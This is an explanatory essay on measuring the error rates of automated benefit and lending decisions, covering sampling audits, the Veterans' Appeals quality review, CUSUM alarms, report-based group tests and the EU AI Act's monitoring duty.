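Auditors first have to settle what counts as an error, which agencies define differently. Ho, Marcus and Ray (2021), in *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, compared the definitions that American agencies use. The Social Security Administration asks whether a decision is factually accurate, procedurally adequate, supported by the record and in line with policy. Under that definition, a right answer reached for a wrong reason can count as an error, which makes sense because the same reasoning may give a wrong answer in the next case. Other agencies ask whether a court would overturn the decision. Officials tend to accept that standard because it comes from outside the agency. But courts often defer to agencies on the facts, so auditors who apply the courts' standard will let some factual mistakes pass.

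The auditors then draw two random samples, one of denials and one of grants. Officials may take more care over cases they know will be checked, so it is safest to draw the samples after the decisions have taken effect. But Ho and his co-authors point out that checking drafts lets officials fix mistakes before they hurt anyone, while the cases are still fresh in their minds. Social Security checks both drafts and decisions that have taken effect.

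Reviewers next decide each sampled case without seeing the first outcome. Someone shuffles the denials and grants together and removes the AI system's verdict and score from each file, because a reviewer who knows the system refused a claim may look for reasons it was right. Reviewers will also disagree. Ho and his co-authors cite two Social Security judges in the same hearing office, with the same claimant population, who granted 89% and 19% of claims. A careful audit therefore gives some files to two reviewers, sends their disagreements to a third, and reports how often the pairs differed.

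Finally, the auditors estimate the error rates, and staff sort the errors by cause and fix what they can. Social Security has done this with human judges. Gerald Ray, who co-wrote the 2021 report, used "heat maps" to see whether an error was common among all the judges or kept coming from one of them. Some persistent errors came from ambiguous policy, and the agency rewrote its guidance. With an AI system, staff would check whether the fault lies in the model, in the software that reads the forms or in the rule itself.

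Appellants can't influence whether a random audit selects their case or how many times it is reviewed. In the invented benefit system, a random sample of 2,000 out of 200,000 denials gives every denied person the same 1-in-100 chance of review, whether they have sent no letters or fifty. Each person can be reviewed only once, so trying again doesn't help.

### What 2,000 cases can measure

Suppose the auditors of the invented system draw 2,000 denials and 2,000 grants, and suppose for now that they never make a mistake. They should find about 100 wrongful denials and 40 wrongful grants. Another random draw would turn up a few more or a few less. The usual 95% margin of error for a rate p in a sample of n cases is

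1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

For the denials that is 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 2,000), or about 1 percentage point.

| | Denials | Grants |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions in the year | 200,000 | 800,000 |
| Decisions sampled | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Errors in the sample | 100 | 40 |
| Estimated error rate | 5% ± 1 point | 2% ± 0.6 points |
| Estimated errors in the year | 10,000 ± 1,900 | 16,000 ± 4,900 |

The margin of error depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on how many decisions the system makes, so 2,000 cases would measure a system a hundred times larger about as well. But halving the margin for denials would take four times as many cases, or 8,000.

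Re-deciding the 4,000 cases uses less than half of the reviewers' capacity of 10,000 cases a year, and it would use the same amount if 44,000 people appealed. The auditors also find wrongful grants, which an appeals process misses when only people who were refused can appeal.

However, the audit is a poor remedy for individuals. It finds only 100 of the 10,000 people wrongly denied, while even the small appeals process that existed before AI tools corrected 2,700 wrongful denials.

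Audits work much better when errors share a cause. Of the 10,000 wrongful denials, 6,000 come from one misread form, so about 60 of the 100 errors in the sample should come from it too. Once engineers have fixed the fault, they can rerun the system on the year's 200,000 denials and find nearly all 6,000 people, including those who would never have appealed. That works only if the agency has kept the files and is willing to reopen old decisions. The 4,000 people harmed by scattered one-off mistakes gain very little, because the sample includes only about 40 of them and doesn't help find the rest.

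A random sample can also miss small faults entirely. If a fault affects k of the 200,000 denied people, the chance that a sample of 2,000 contains none of them is about e^(−k/100). For a fault that wrongs 100 people, that chance is 37%. A fault has to wrong about 300 people before the auditors have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and they can't recognize a pattern from a single case.

### When the auditors make mistakes too

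The margin of error covers only the luck of the draw. If the auditors are as fallible as the invented system's appeal reviewers, who reverse 90% of wrongful denials and 10% of rightful ones, they will mark as wrong

0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14

of the denials they sample. They would report an error rate of 14%, give or take 1.5 points, when the truth is 5%. Most of the "errors" would be their own, because rightful denials are so much more common than wrongful ones.

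Auditors who know how often they go wrong can undo the distortion. They subtract their false-alarm rate from the observed rate and divide by the difference between the two reversal rates:

(0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.05.

To learn how often they raise false alarms and miss real errors, auditors need a smaller set of cases whose correct outcomes have been established more thoroughly, for example by examining the claimant again. Correcting the audit's result for these mistakes also widens the margin of error to about 1.9 percentage points. Alternatively, the audit could count an error only when two auditors independently agree on it. That would cut false alarms from 10% to 1% but miss 19% of real errors. In this example, the remaining false alarms and the missed errors happen to cancel, giving an error rate of 5%. In practice, two people reading the same file will share some misjudgments.

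Shared errors are a bigger danger when the second reviewer is another AI model. If it misreads the same form that the first system misread, it will uphold all 6,000 wrongful denials that the mistake caused, and the auditors will report an error rate of 2%.

### Small groups

An average error rate can hide a group that the system treats much worse than everyone else. Suppose 4,000 of the 200,000 denied claimants have a rare illness and the system is wrong about a fifth of them. A simple random sample of 2,000 will contain about 40 people from the group and about eight errors among them. The formula gives an error rate of 20% plus or minus 12 points, but it is rough for a sample this small (a more careful method gives a range from about 10% to 35%). The auditors could say that the group's error rate is probably higher than the 5% average, but they could estimate the difference only very roughly.

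Stratified sampling deals with this by dividing the cases into groups and sampling some groups more heavily. If the auditors drew 400 cases from the group and 1,600 from everyone else, they would measure the group's error rate to within about 4 points. The margin on the overall estimate would grow only slightly, from 0.96 points to 1.02.

The auditors have to weight the results because the group makes up only 2% of denials. They should find about 80 errors among the 400 denials sampled from the group and 75 among the other 1,600, which are error rates of 20% and 4.7%. The overall error rate is then 2% of 20% plus 98% of 4.7%, or about 5%. Dividing all 155 errors by 2,000 would overstate it at 7.8%.

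Stratifying requires auditors to suspect in advance which kinds of case have problems and to have the data to sort cases by kind. In their 2021 report, Ho and colleagues warn that an agency that samples some kinds of claim more heavily may end up mostly checking claims from one sex or one ethnic group, and that officials who know which claims get extra scrutiny may neglect the others.

### From welfare claims to a general method

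The idea of auditing benefit decisions in this way is about as old as the modern right to a hearing. Three years after *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure, adopted *Quality Assurance Systems in the Adjudication of Claims of Entitlement to Benefits* (1973). ACUS noted that claimants often lack the money or help to pursue an appeal, so it urged agencies to build statistical systems for measuring the accuracy, timeliness and fairness of their decisions. It recommended that agencies set standards, continuously evaluate their decisions against them, and use the results to improve. It also recommended that they find out how far a claimant's resources, social status and access to help affected the outcome.

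Jerry Mashaw, a law professor, wrote the supporting report, dated June 1974. In the version ACUS published, he called this kind of management "the management side" of due process. His definition of a decision included both allowed and refused claims, at every level of the agency, with or without a hearing.

According to Ho, Marcus and Ray, Mashaw argued that checking a sample of decisions costs less than checking them all and reveals patterns, so an agency can separate systematic errors from random ones. He also argued that sampling pushes an agency to fix the source of its errors, because it knows that most of them remain uncorrected. An agency that checks every case and corrects each mistake as it goes has less reason to ask why the mistakes keep happening. He thought appeals could not serve these purposes because they are "mysteriously selective".

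Fifty years later, Ho and his co-authors found that he had been right about appeals. Whether somebody appeals often depends on factors unrelated to the quality of the decision, such as having a lawyer or, for an immigrant, being in detention. Appeals can take years, so agencies learn from them late. By the early 2000s, Social Security had learned that its judges' decisions came back for much the same reasons year after year. Ho and his co-authors read the *Mathews* test as requiring accuracy across the whole system, which an agency can achieve only by measuring its own accuracy.

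According to *Recommendation 2021-10 (Quality Assurance)* (2021) from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), quality assurance systems, unlike appeals, are not primarily meant to correct individual cases, and agencies often run them to supplement appeals rather than replace them.

### The Board of Veterans' Appeals

The strongest evidence on how random audits perform comes from the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears veterans' appeals within the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), mostly over disability compensation. In 1998 the Board set up a quality review team of full-time staff attorneys, who read a random selection of draft opinions. When they found a legal error, they sent the judge a memorandum so that the judge could correct the opinion before the Board issued it. The programme was meant to measure accuracy and to reduce the number of decisions reversed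 or sent back by the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims, which hears appeals from the Board.

For nearly 15 years, the team reviewed 5–10% of drafts. The Board chose these drafts by lottery, so the reviewed and unreviewed cases were alike on average except for the review. *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) used this as a natural experiment, with internal data on nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016. It found that review had no appreciable effect on whether veterans appealed or on whether the court reversed the decision. The estimates were precise, so a shortage of data does not explain the result.

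The researchers concluded that the failure was probably built into the programme. The attorneys who were meant to catch errors also produced the Board's "accuracy rate", the share of sampled opinions without an error. Each error they recorded gave a judge a chance to fix an opinion, but also lowered the rate that the Board reported to Congress. *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an article by two of the researchers for the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that the attorneys flagged defective reasoning at one-sixth of the rate at which the court found it in the same decisions. When veterans appealed opinions that the attorneys had passed as error-free, the court reversed them or sent them back three-quarters of the time, while the Board reported accuracy of 91–95%.

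David Ames, a coauthor of the study, had run the review office. In Stanford SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, he said the work had wasted some of the Board's best attorneys on "an essentially arbitrary number" when they could have been reducing errors.

In its comments on a later government review, the Board defended its record by pointing out that the court reverses outright only one or two dozen of the 7,000–9,000 appeals it receives each year. It added that most returned cases come back because both sides agreed to it, often over whether the judge explained the decision well enough, and that more than 92% of the Board's decisions are never appealed. Court officials, however, said that such agreements generally involve an admission that the VA made a mistake or needs more information. The lack of an appeal doesn't prove much, since the 2019 study found that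 errors were about as common among decisions nobody appealed as among decisions in general. Even if the court is too strict, it was equally strict with reviewed and unreviewed cases, so its strictness cannot explain the finding that review made no difference. At most, it means that no reviewer could have predicted what the court would object to, in which case the programme could not have met its goal.

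If judges applied lessons from the memoranda to the rest of their work, this kind of comparison would miss the effect, because the unreviewed cases would improve too. The court still sends back most of the cases it sees, which gives no sign that judges did this.

It is uncertain how well the result carries over to AI systems. The Board's reviewers had to persuade about 90 judges, who were free to ignore them and had quotas to meet. Engineers can change an AI system directly, but the incentive to record few errors would be the same.

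The companion article *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, argues that neither courts nor managers can fix this alone. It proposes combining outside intervention, oversight by people with a stake in the decisions, and internal management. Its detailed prescriptions are based on a pilot that Ames designed while he ran the review office. The 2021 report also recommends that agencies publish the exact criteria their reviewers use, have reviewers check one another, and compare the audit's verdicts with the results of appeals. If courts send back decisions that reviewers called error-free as often as unreviewed ones, the agency should rethink its standard. The Board would have failed this test on the 2019 study's figures.

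### What government auditors found later

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the Board's programme after the study came out. GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023) reports that the Board sampled about 300 draft decisions a month, enough to estimate its yearly accuracy to within about 1.5 percentage points. In the 2022 fiscal year, reviewers found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts under the newer of the Board's two appeals procedures, an accuracy rate of 91.9% against a target of 92%. But over the same few years, the court sent back, in whole or in part, about 80% of the Board decisions that veterans appealed.

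The definition of error explains at least part of the gap. Reviewers looked only for errors that the Board calls "undebatable", and they could send feedback to a judge only if the head of the office and a majority of its attorneys agreed that a case contained one. About three-quarters of the court's reasons for returning cases concerned inadequate explanations, which are nearly always open to debate.

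GAO also found that one official calculated the accuracy rate and nobody checked the work. The Board had lost the original error data for two of the four years GAO examined. It supplied two versions of another set of data, and its staff could not explain why they differed. It did not track whether judges corrected the errors that reviewers reported, and it had not studied why errors happened. One common type of error, in which the Board ruled on an issue outside its jurisdiction, fell from about 20% of errors to 4% in 2022, and officials did not know why.

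By July 2025, GAO had closed two of its four recommendations because the Board had adopted written procedures, assigned a second official to certify the calculation, and begun recording how many judges say they will correct the errors reported to them. The other two remain open. The Board has hired a consultant to help it study the causes of errors. It refuses to study whether its judges decide similar cases consistently, saying this would threaten their independence.

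### Who defines the error and chooses the sample

The Board's experience shows how a decision-maker can produce a reassuring audit without falsifying anything. If the auditors of the invented system counted only one wrongful denial in six, they would report an error rate of 0.8%, plus or minus 0.4 percentage points. A larger sample would narrow the margin of error without correcting the undercount. Ho and his co-authors also warn that pressure to raise the accuracy rate may lead reviewers to apply the same written standard more leniently, and they cite an agency where this happened.

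A decision-maker can also bias the sample. In the early 1980s, Social Security's Bellmon Review initially targeted judges who were especially likely to allow benefits. Checking grants is a legitimate part of an audit, but an agency that mostly checks generous judges teaches all its judges to refuse more claims. The programme led to litigation and a political backlash that ended it. In 1984 a federal court criticised a Social Security quality review programme for an "unjustifiable preoccupation with allowance rates". A company that wanted its AI system to refuse more claims could do the same by sampling only payments, and could still truthfully say that it audits thousands of decisions at random.

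Independent auditors make audits harder to abuse. In the US Code's *Quality Assurance*, Congress requires the VA's benefits administration, which makes the first decisions on veterans' claims, to run a quality programme that meets the government's general standards for independence. However, outsiders know less about the work, and officials may distrust their feedback. One compromise is to put reviewers in a separate office from the people they review. Another is to have an outsider control the steps that are easiest to abuse, by defining errors in advance, drawing the sample and publishing the raw counts, while experienced staff re-decide the cases.

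### When companies do not comply

Private companies rarely have an outside auditor like GAO. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, was an early attempt to make them audit their systems. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

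These bias audits measure less than an aggregate audit. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.75. Nobody re-decides the applications, so the ratio doesn't measure whether the tool rejected the wrong people. A tool that was equally wrong about everyone would get a perfect result. The law sets no minimum ratio.

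Few employers appear to have published even this much. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. A missing report may mean that an employer uses no such tool, thinks the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring it.

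The city did not find out either. It relied mainly on complaints, but rejected candidates can hardly complain about a tool they don't know exists. The New York State Comptroller's office reported in December 2025 that the responsible department had received two complaints in about two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. A law that left less to employers would have a regulator decide who is covered and choose the auditor. Employers in New York hire their own auditors, as do the largest platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act.

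### What an adversary can still do

An adversary who can't choose the sample can still change what it contains, for example by adding junk claims. Suppose someone uses AI agents to file 200,000 hopeless claims, and the hypothetical system rightly denies them all. The number of wrongly denied people is still 10,000, but they now make up 2.5% of denials instead of 5%. If the agency published only the rate, it would seem to have halved its errors. Publishing the estimated number of wrongly denied people as well would show that it hadn't, although the estimate becomes less precise, at 10,000 plus or minus 2,700. Sampling people instead of claims would also help if most of the junk came from a few accounts.

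Forged evidence does more damage, because auditors who re-read the same file will be fooled by the same document. Suppose that 6,000 of the 16,000 wrongful grants rest on forged medical certificates that reviewers cannot detect. The auditors will find 25 wrongful grants in their sample instead of 40 and estimate the error rate at 1.25%. If AI tools then made forgery so easy that the 6,000 grew to 30,000, the true rate would rise to about 5%, but the audit would still report 1.25%. Continuous tracking of the same figure would miss the increase too. The fake Brazilian certificates are an early example of this method, though they were detected.

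An auditor can get around this by checking evidence outside the file, for example by asking the doctor whether she signed the certificate or having another doctor examine the claimant. That would be far too expensive for 44,000 appeals, but an audit has a fixed number of cases, and the agency could do it for 400 of the 2,000 sampled grants. If 5% of grants were wrongful and the checks caught them all, the agency would find about 20 among the 400, enough to show that 1.25% was far too low. The checks would take longer than re-reading a file, and honest claimants picked at random would have to attend an examination. The checks also need a source that the adversary doesn't control, such as a doctor or employer who can confirm a record. If the only evidence of pain is what the claimant wrote, the auditor has no such source.

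## Monitoring error rates continuously

Suppose a software update in July raises the share of the invented benefit system's denials that are wrongful from 5% to 8%. An audit of the whole year would find an error rate of about 6.5%, which alone would not show that the rate rose in July. By the end of December, the system would have wrongly denied about 3,000 more people than at the old rate.

Statistical error monitoring can reveal such a change within weeks, and the date of the change helps engineers decide which update to examine first.

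### What a monitor can watch

The most reliable input is a small weekly audit in which reviewers re-decide a random sample of that week's denials. It also takes the most reviewer time.

Using later outcomes to monitor errors costs less. A court may reverse a decision, or a claimant whose benefit the agency stopped may be admitted to hospital with the same condition. However, these outcomes arrive late, and the decision can change them. A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. A woman who loses her disability benefit may go back to work in pain because she needs the money, and her payslips would look like evidence that the system was right.

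Ignoring this effect can make a monitor raise too many or too few alarms, according to *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023). One correction in that paper gives more weight to outcomes from cases that were unlikely to be handled as they were, but it works only if similar cases had some chance of being decided either way. If a system refuses every claim of a certain kind, the agency has nothing to compare those refusals with unless it grants a few such claims at random.

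Affected people can also send in reports, which cost the agency little and may reveal faults that nobody thought to look for. But what the reports reveal depends heavily on who bothers to send them.

### An alarm rule in full

Here is one rule for the invented system. Each week, reviewers re-decide 200 randomly chosen denials and count the wrongful ones. A clerk subtracts 13 from that count and adds the result to a running total, which goes back to zero whenever it would fall below zero. The clerk raises an alarm when the total reaches 12. If Xₜ is the number of errors in week t and Sₜ is the running total, then

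Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Xₜ − 13), with an alarm when Sₜ ≥ 12.

Reviewers find an average of 10 errors a week when the error rate is 5%, and 16 when it is 8%. Each week, the running total changes by the number of errors minus 13, the midpoint, but it never falls below zero. It therefore tends to stay close to zero at 5% and to climb by 3 a week at 8%. If the weekly counts are 9, 17, 16, 17 and 16, the totals are 0, 4, 7, 11 and 14, and the alarm comes in the fifth week. This method, called a CUSUM (cumulative sum) control chart, dates from 1954.

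If the error rate rises to 8% while the total is at zero, the alarm comes after about 4.6 weeks on average. By then the system has wrongly denied about 530 more people than it would have at the old rate. If the rate stays at 5%, a false alarm occurs about once every 2,500 weeks, or 48 years. Both figures assume the reviewers make no mistakes. The table compares the rule with two simpler ones that look at each week separately.

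| Rule | False alarms at a 5% error rate | Average wait after a rise to 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 16 or more errors in one week | One every 23 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 22 or more errors in one week | One every 2,100 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Running total reaches 12 | One every 2,500 weeks | 4.6 weeks |

The 16-error rule would be reasonable for a single check but not for weekly ones. A system with a 5% error rate produces that many errors in only 4.4% of weeks, but over a year the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − 0.044)^52, or about 90%. Staff who investigate two or three false alarms a year will soon stop taking alarms seriously. Raising the limit to 22 solves that problem but makes the wait for a real alarm much longer, because a run of moderately bad weeks doesn't trigger one. The running total adds those weeks together, so it can detect the problem sooner.

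Sequential tests account for repeated looks at accumulating data. *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (2023) compared several ways of checking a deployed model repeatedly, with a target false-alarm rate of 5%. When the model's accuracy had not changed, the CUSUM schemes stayed close to the target, while repeated ordinary tests without a correction far exceeded it. Any such rule needs a trustworthy baseline. In simulations for *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022), a CUSUM monitor reached its target false-alarm rate of 10% only as the amount of clean earlier data grew.

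The rule requires re-deciding 200 cases a week, or 10,400 a year, which is slightly more than the hypothetical system's entire capacity of 10,000 reviews. If the agency re-decided 50 cases a week and subtracted 3.25 instead of 13, it would need only 2,600 reviews a year, but the average wait would be about 16 weeks.

Reviewers' mistakes cause further delay. If reviewers are as error-prone as the auditors described earlier, they will report about 28 errors in an average week at the 5% rate, and the clerk's total will reach 12 in the first week. The agency could recalibrate the rule around 28, but because of the extra noise, keeping the same false-alarm rate would lengthen the average wait to roughly three months. Reviewers may also become stricter over time, which would look the same as a deteriorating AI system. To tell the two apart, the agency can slip old cases with well-established answers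 into each week's batch.

The junk claims that dilute an audit's error rate can also keep the alarm from going off. If 200,000 of them double the number of denials while wrongful denials rise from 10,000 to 16,000, the share of denials that are wrongful falls from 5% to 4%, so reviewers find about 8 errors a week and the total stays near zero. To detect the increase, the agency would need a second chart that tracks the estimated number of people wrongly denied.

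### Why the overturn rate misleads

The overturn rate looks like an attractive alternative because the agency already has it and needs no extra reviews. But it depends on who appeals as well as on how often the AI system errs. If s is again the wrongly denied people's share of appeals, and p₁ and p₂ are the reversal rates for wrongful and rightful denials, then

overturn rate = s × p₁ + (1 − s) × p₂.

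Before AI tools, the share of appeals from wrongly denied people, s, was 61% in the invented system. If people use AI tools to appeal up to three times each, as before, and the agency can hear all the appeals, s falls to about 7%. The last column of the table also assumes that the system itself gets worse.

| | Before AI tools | With AI tools | With AI tools and a worse system |
|---|---|---|---|
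| Denials that are wrongful | 5% | 5% | 8% |
| Appeals heard | 4,900 | 99,380 | 100,448 |
| Reversals | 2,890 | 24,538 | 27,549 |
| Overturn rate | 59% | 25% | 27% |

The AI system makes the same decisions in the first two columns, but a manager who watched the overturn rate would conclude that the system had improved greatly, and one who watched the number of reversals would think it had become eight times worse. In the last column, the system makes 60% more wrongful denials than before, but the overturn rate is still less than half its original level.

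Appeals also leave out everyone who doesn't file. Before AI tools, that was most of the people wrongly denied, and those who do file may not be typical. Suppose a fault wrongs 3,000 people in a poor region, where 5% appeal, and 1,000 in a richer one, where 30% do. The agency receives 150 appeals from the poor region and 300 from the richer one, so it would probably send its investigators to the wrong region. AI tools may lead some people to appeal who wouldn't have before, but the agency can't tell from appeals alone how many still don't.

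The reasons for reversals remain useful as clues to shared faults, whatever the overturn rate is.

### Finding a pattern in individual reports

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for groups that a system harms unusually often, using only reports from people who believe the system wronged them. These reports are as selective as appeals, but the test can allow for some of the selection.

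The database's administrator first defines the population that the system affects, such as everyone who applied for a loan, and the groups to test. The groups may overlap and can combine features such as age and sex. The administrator must know each group's share of the population. As reports come in, the test checks whether a group's share of the reports is more than β times its share of the population, where the administrator chooses β.

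In the audit example, people with a rare illness made up 2% of denied claimants, and the system was wrong about 20% of them, compared with 5% overall. If wrongly denied people in every group are equally likely to report, and nobody else reports, the group will account for 8% of reports, four times its share of denials. With β set at 2, the test has to show that the group's share of reports is above 4%.

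One version of the test works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and, before each report arrives, stakes some money on it coming from the group. The odds would be fair if the group made up exactly 4% of reports. At the largest stake the test allows, a report from the group multiplies the gambler's money by 1.96, and any other report multiplies it by 0.96. If the group's true share is 4% or less, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches $1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000, however often the administrator checks. With 100 groups and the same limit for each, the chance of wrongly flagging any of them is at most 10%.

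For the rare-illness group, the gambler would reach $1,000 after about 420 reports at the largest stake, or around seven weeks if 3,000 people report each year. The actual test adjusts its stake as reports come in, so it would probably take a little longer.

### What the test assumes about who reports

The test can show that a group is over-represented among reports, but its members may just be more likely to complain. Dai and colleagues therefore consider how many reports each group files per harmful decision. If no group's ratio is more than b times the population's, any group the test flags has a rate of harm at least β/b times the average. In their example, no group over-reports by more than 25% and the test flags a group at β = 1.75, so that group's rate of harm is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

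A second calculation estimates the rate of harm itself. Let t be the rate at which harmed people in the group report, and f the rate at which unharmed people in it report, both measured relative to the average reporting rate of the whole population. The share of the group that suffered harm is then at least

(β − f) / (t − f).

With β = 1.5, t = 2 and f = 1, that gives at least half the group. But b, t and f can't be determined from the reports alone, so the administrator has to assume values or estimate them from other data. A wrong assumption can make a group that only reports more often look like one that is harmed more often.

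The test also misses harm that is spread evenly across the groups it compares. The misread form wrongs 6,000 people in the invented system, but no age group, sex or illness will stand out if those people are spread across them in proportion. The test could still find the fault if the database recorded which form each person used and the test treated each form's users as a group.

### Results on vaccines and mortgages

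Dai and colleagues first tried the method on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The reports came from VAERS, an American database in which patients may report side effects and manufacturers and health workers must report some of them. The researchers replayed the 2021 reports in order of arrival and monitored 29 groups defined by age and sex. With β = 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. Later medical studies also found the highest risk in young males.

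The researchers knew in hindsight to look at myocarditis, but they suggest that case studies from early 2021 would have led an administrator to do the same. They also had to estimate the number of vaccinated people in each group by multiplying separate figures for age and sex.

Mortgage decisions are closer to the decisions an AI system makes. Dai and colleagues used 2019 data on about 183,000 applicants to three of the largest American lenders. They counted a refusal as harmful if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio, and they tested 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. No reporting database existed, so they simulated three reporting patterns: people with healthy finances reporting most, everyone reporting, and people with the worst finances reporting most.

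With β = 1.2, the betting test raised its first alarm after 403 to 638 reports on average, depending on who reported. The first group it flagged had a true rate of harm between 1.65 and 1.70 times the average. Larger values of β made the test far slower. At 1.8 it needed about 4,600 to 16,400 reports, and in one of the 100 trials with the best-behaved reporters it had not stopped after 40,000.

A quicker version of the test relies on an approximation that holds only with large numbers of reports, and its results were easier to distort. At β = 1.6, when people with the worst finances reported most, it stopped after 271 reports on average, but the groups it flagged had suffered harm only 1.05 times as often as average. This is a serious weakness if reporters may be dishonest. A healthy debt ratio also does not prove that a denial was wrong, so even the study's true rates are only a rough guide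 to wrongful denials.

### From a test to a reporting system

Besides a statistical test, monitoring needs someone to collect reports and a plan for acting on them. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose a system in which people report their experiences with a specific AI system, an administrator pools the reports, and certain results lead to action agreed in advance. The administrator could be the company that runs the AI system, an organisation that uses it, or an outsider such as a regulator or a charity. The company can fix faults directly but may hide what it finds. An outsider can bring legal or media pressure, but knows little beyond what the reports contain and may run out of money.

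Dai and colleagues contrast VAERS with the American database of consumer financial complaints, where the regulator passes each complaint to the firm, which must respond. They know of no case in which the pooled complaints led to enforcement or legislation, although academics have found troubling patterns in them. VAERS staff look for side effects that occur unusually often with one vaccine and investigate those they find.

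This position paper does not test the system it proposes. Its authors believe that no public reporting system of this kind is in mainstream use for AI. They accept that people may not file reports if doing so is a burden or if they don't know they can, and that others may try to game the system, as when crowds of users "review bomb" a product.

### How false reports could poison the signal

A small number of false reports can mislead the test. Suppose the invented agency receives 3,000 honest reports a year, or about 58 a week, and the AI system treats people with the rare illness no worse than anyone else. People with the illness would send about one report a week. If an adversary adds four false ones a week in their name, the group's share of reports rises from 2% to about 8%, and the test flags the group within about seven weeks, after fewer than 30 false reports. Someone who files fraudulent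 claims for that illness might do this hoping the agency will become more lenient.

Hiding a real problem takes more work. If the system does harm the group and the group supplies 8% of honest reports, an adversary has to add about 58 false reports a week from outside the group, or about 3,000 a year, to bring its share down to 4%. This is feasible if an AI agent can write and submit them. A decision-maker who would rather not find the problem has a motive to add false reports or to tolerate them.

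The guarantee against false alarms doesn't help here because it concerns the share of reports a group files, not whether they are true. The mortgage simulations varied how likely different people were to report, but did not include coordination between them.

As a defence, the agency could print a unique code on each decision letter and accept only one report per code. This would keep out outsiders without a letter and prevent a claimant with one letter from reporting fifty times. But the 190,000 people who were rightly denied would also have valid codes, and an adversary could get more codes by filing junk claims.

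The agency therefore also needs a check that reporters can't influence. When the test flags a group, reviewers can re-decide 50 denials drawn at random from it and confirm the alarm if at least 7 were wrongful. This will happen about 90% of the time if the group's true error rate is 20%, but only about 1% of the time if it is 5%, like everyone else's. An adversary could still waste reviewers' time by getting one group after another flagged, so the agency should limit how many of these checks it runs each month. It could also verify a random subset of reports, as Dai and colleagues suggest, and stop relying on the pooled figures when too many of those reports turn out to be false.

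### Europe's monitoring duty

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems (the organisations that develop them) to set up and document a monitoring system that is proportionate to the risks. The monitoring system must collect and analyse data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime, so that the provider can check whether the AI system still complies with the Act. The data may come from deployers (the organisations that use the system) or from other sources, according to the text reproduced in Springlex's *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan* (2024).

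The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, kept the basic monitoring duty but changed the details. Each provider still needs a written monitoring plan. The Commission must issue guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, but Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that providers no longer have to follow a Commission template.

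According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the postponed rules for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 72 is in a different chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems and tests compliance with those rules, so, like Article 86, it probably has little effect before then. Systems already in use on those dates are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A bank could therefore keep an old credit-scoring system outside the Act for years by not changing its design significantly.

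Article 72 does not specify how many cases a provider should sample, what error rate is acceptable or when an alarm should sound. A provider that wanted fewer alarms could raise the hypothetical system's threshold from 12 to 40, which would lengthen the average wait for an alarm from under five weeks to about fourteen.

### Who has to act on an alarm

Under the AI Act, the provider has to act first. If it has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules, Article 20 requires it to correct, disable or withdraw the system. Providers must also report serious incidents to the authorities, although a rise in the error rate from 5% to 8% may not count as a serious incident. If a benefits agency bought its system from a company, the agency would be the deployer and the company the provider, so the agency could have the evidence of errors while the company had the duty to fix the software.

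If the provider does nothing, the national market surveillance authority can step in. The Commission's AI Office takes that role for some systems, including those built by the developer of their underlying general-purpose model and those that form part of very large online platforms. The amended Act allows the AI Office to act on a complaint, inspect premises, order access to the system and impose penalties. A national authority can ask the AI Office to investigate one of these systems, and the AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will. In the hypothetical system, about 2,000 more people would be wrongly denied in four months than at the old error rate.

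Outside these rules, perhaps nobody has a duty to respond. Dai and colleagues describe a Mozilla study that pooled reports from YouTube users and found that the site's recommendations were disproportionately responsible for videos they regretted watching. YouTube publicly discussed the study but never said whether it had changed its algorithm as a result.

A decision-maker can reduce the risk by naming one official who must answer each alarm by a deadline, publishing every alarm with its outcome, and deciding in advance what happens if the official misses the deadline. For the invented agency, sending every denial to human staff would mean about 3,800 cases a week, when its reviewers can handle 10,000 a year, or about 190 a week. Returning to the previous version of the software would take less work. That would help if an update caused the rise, but not if the cause is outside the software,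 such as a hospital chain that has started using a new form.

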